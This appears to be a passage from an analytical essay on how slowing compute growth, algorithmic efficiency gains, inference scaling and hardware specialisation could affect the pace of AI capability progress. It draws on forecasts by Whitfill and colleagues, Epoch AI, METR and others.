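Companies also use compute to run experiments that find better algorithms. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. Epoch AI expects that if compute grows more slowly, companies will run fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new methods harder to discover. The size of this effect is uncertain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

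The third route is to use more inference per task, as reasoning models do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that the first of these models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Companies can also trade one kind of compute for the other. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply that using ten times as much training compute has the same effect as using about 9 to 90 times as much inference compute.

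Spending more on inference helps AI agents only up to a point. METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After more than $10,000 of preliminary runs, it estimated that the budget above which people are better value than AI agents is $3,000 or less. Cheaper chips would raise that threshold somewhat, but cheaper tokens help little once agents have run out of good ideas.

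### The compute-slowdown forecast

Whitfill and colleagues combine the first two routes in a simple model:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ / (algorithmic efficiency)^β

The function F has to be estimated from data. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much a given amount of compute achieves, so it doubles if a new method reaches the same result with half the compute. The exponent λ describes how much running more experiments helps, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

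When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, with both measured in doublings per year. Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency then both follow growth in total compute. If F is a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To check the shape of F, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family share nearly the same methods, so differences in their performance come mainly from compute. A single slope fitted the data well, with ten times as much training compute making the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

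The forecast uses OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, which Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years it uses OpenAI's own projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and then assumes growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. This delays the point at which AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches any given task length later at that standard, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

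If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays grow, and one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues present the scenario mainly as an illustration, and two of its inputs should be treated with caution.

The forecast assumes that operations per dollar keep improving as fast as they did in 2018–2025. That rate includes one-off gains from shorter number formats. If hardware progress slows as well, the delay will be longer.

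Second, the time horizon has grown faster than the old trend. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours that METR measured in spring 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives doubling times of four to seven months. At that pace, AI would reach one-month tasks between mid-2027 and spring 2028, before the projected slowdown has much effect. The slowdown would mainly delay longer tasks.

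Recent progress also raises doubts about whether capability growth is strictly proportional to compute growth. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability scores rose nearly twice as fast after about April 2024 as before, although compute growth had not doubled. Their method also detects an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contain none, so this result would be weak evidence on its own. However, METR's time horizons show a similar change, and the change fits the arrival of reasoning models.

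### Why the assumption about algorithms matters

In this model, algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute allows. The table compares that assumption with the opposite extreme, in which efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year regardless of how fast compute grows. The table uses the slope from the Llama and Qwen models. With fourfold growth in compute, both versions reproduce the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025.

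| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute | Doubling time if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 9 months |
| 1.5-fold (spending up 10%, hardware up 37%) | 23 months | 11 months |
| 1.2-fold (spending up 10%, hardware up 8%) | 56 months | 13 months |

The rate of hardware progress matters a great deal to a capability forecast if algorithmic progress depends on compute. In that case, once spending levels off, mistakenly using the CPU rate more than doubles the forecast time between doublings. If algorithms improve on their own, the same mistake adds only two months.

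The truth probably lies between the extremes, because researchers contribute ideas as well as experiments. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which progress also depends on the number of researchers. Halving compute growth then reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The results are similar because this version still assumes that a shortage of compute can hold researchers back.

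### How fast do algorithms improve?

By most estimates, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, which imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months. One of them comes from an earlier study by Epoch AI and others, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which has shaped many forecasts.

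Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild the total from individual inventions. Neil Thompson co-wrote both this paper and the one on fast and slow lanes.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9- to 37-fold |
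| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Epoch AI, informal guess for all training | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.1-fold | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | about 1.5-fold | – |

The ranges are wide because companies publish little about training compute, and because the result depends on how much capability an analyst attributes to compute. Ho and colleagues estimated about fivefold a year when they used the original Llama models to measure the effect of compute, but 20-fold when they used Llama 3.1. They could not explain the difference.

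*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a much smaller role for algorithms among the best models. Over the period it studied, training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for a modest level of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. This suggests that better algorithms have done more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to create new ones.

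### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues found that the value of a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and about a 29th to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the size of large runs in 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

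This one change and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the doublings in the 3,360-fold gain reconstructed for 2012–2023. Most of the other inventions tested each saved less than half the compute. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore come from using a few ideas in ever larger runs. If so, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress even if researchers remained as inventive.

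The measured rate of this progress can depend on the baseline. As training runs grow, a modern transformer with separate experts increases its advantage over an LSTM by 63% a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

The main weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 operations to runs about 100,000 times as large. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than network design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and data from a small 2019 collection to a much larger and better filtered one from 2025. In their small-scale tests, most of the improvement came from the data.

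Better data would also explain why AI kept improving in a year when, according to Epoch AI, training compute hardly grew. Companies could still improve their data during a chip shortage, although filtering text and generating new examples take compute too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithms would have improved more slowly without the new data centres. The experiments so far are too small to answer that.

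### Could AI research make up for slower compute?

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. If they did enough of it, progress could speed up even without new chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption.

Tadepalli models this case with a fixed number of chips and researchers. AI must be able to do a growing share of research tasks and also do more research per unit of compute. Without the second improvement, the same chips are spread across more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Progress accelerates if every doubling of total research effort more than doubles both what the chips can contribute and the limit on research set by tasks only humans can do.

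He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough. The efficiency estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in that result. His model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it gives little reason to dismiss the bottleneck that Whitfill and colleagues assume.

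Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, although this figure has been rising.

### Does uneven hardware make uneven capabilities?

Arithmetic on AI chips has improved faster than memory or CPUs, so AI might improve most at work limited by arithmetic speed, less at work that needs long chains of tokens, and least at work that waits for outside tools. Nobody appears to have compared capability gains across these three kinds of work.

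The evidence for work that relies on arithmetic is indirect but good. Training uses a lot of arithmetic, and using more has raised scores on a wide range of tests. This helps with every kind of task the model does, including those that run slowly after training.

At 114 tokens per second, a model takes 2.4 hours to produce a chain of reasoning a million tokens long. If memory bandwidth grows by 30% a year, the same chain will still take about 40 minutes five years later. METR's time horizon hardly reflects this delay, because it measures tasks by the time a person would need.

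A company can use idle arithmetic capacity to run many shorter attempts at a problem in parallel. This works best when software can pick out the right answer, as it can with formal proofs or programs that come with tests. Hardware progress may therefore help more with work that is easy to check than with work that needs one long line of thought, though this is a plausible inference rather than a finding.

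The evidence on outside tools also concerns only how fast models complete tasks. A laboratory experiment or a six-week training run takes just as long however fast the model is. There is no good evidence on whether models improve more slowly at tasks that require such experiments or training runs.

The differences researchers have found between models seem to come from training choices. Ho and colleagues report that Anthropic's models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, while some do worse than predicted on an image-based one. Google's models do better than predicted on the image-based benchmark. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering. All these models run on chips built for matrix multiplication, so hardware is an unlikely explanation.

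### Will the fast lane widen and finance itself?

On an optimistic reading, cheaper AI computation leads people to use AI for tasks that ordinary programs used to do, as has begun to happen in weather forecasting. The extra chip sales pay for better chips, as they once did for CPUs, and better chips lead people to use AI for still more tasks.

The financial half of the argument has some support. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more compute and data, which make AI better still. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, outside investment still pays for most of their spending, so that spending depends partly on investors' expectations, which can change much faster than chip technology.

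By a rough estimate from the same model, the loop through training compute would accelerate progress by itself only if each ECI point brought in about 15% more money. If the index rises by 15 points in a year while revenue triples, revenue grows by only about 7% per point. Adding the 9% effect on research would put the two loops combined roughly at the threshold. This combined estimate is probably too high, because some of the revenue comes from more people using the same models, and because a chip shortage prevents companies from buying proportionally more compute with the extra money.

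The claim that AI draws work away from ordinary programs is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI agents also create work for ordinary programs by using them as tools.

For many tasks, a neural network costs so much more to run than an ordinary program that better chips can't close the gap. A language model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, so a ten-token answer to a sum takes about 1.4 trillion operations, while an ordinary program needs one addition on a CPU. Even if an operation on an AI chip cost a thousandth as much as one on a CPU, the ordinary program would be more than a billion times cheaper. Neural networks make sense where nobody knows how to write an exact program, or where the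 exact program takes a great deal of computation, as in weather forecasting. The use of AI chips can therefore grow a great deal through new work while payrolls and bank transactions stay on CPUs.

### Is specialised hardware a sign of narrower progress?

The same facts also support a pessimistic reading. If companies now need special chips for one family of methods, the easy gains that every field once shared may be gone, and future gains will benefit fewer fields.

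Some developments fit this, such as the GB300's loss of 64-bit speed and the shrinking room for gains from shorter numbers and matrix circuits. These are reasons to expect slower hardware progress and fewer benefits for other fields, but they don't show that AI itself will become narrower.

A chip built for matrix multiplication can run a network that translates, writes programs and recognises images. AI's broadest advances came after researchers moved to GPUs in 2012. Capability has also stayed fairly general. A single number per model explains about 80% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks with the most data. If progress were narrowing, a single number should explain less of this variation over time, which future data could test.

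A better argument for narrower gains doesn't depend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI research needs some abilities, such as making code run faster, much more than others. Software can easily check the results of this kind of work, so AI may improve at it quickly while abilities needed in the broader economy lag behind.

Such a burst could also end early. Suppose two steps in making a model each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, the whole process would still need half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other step.
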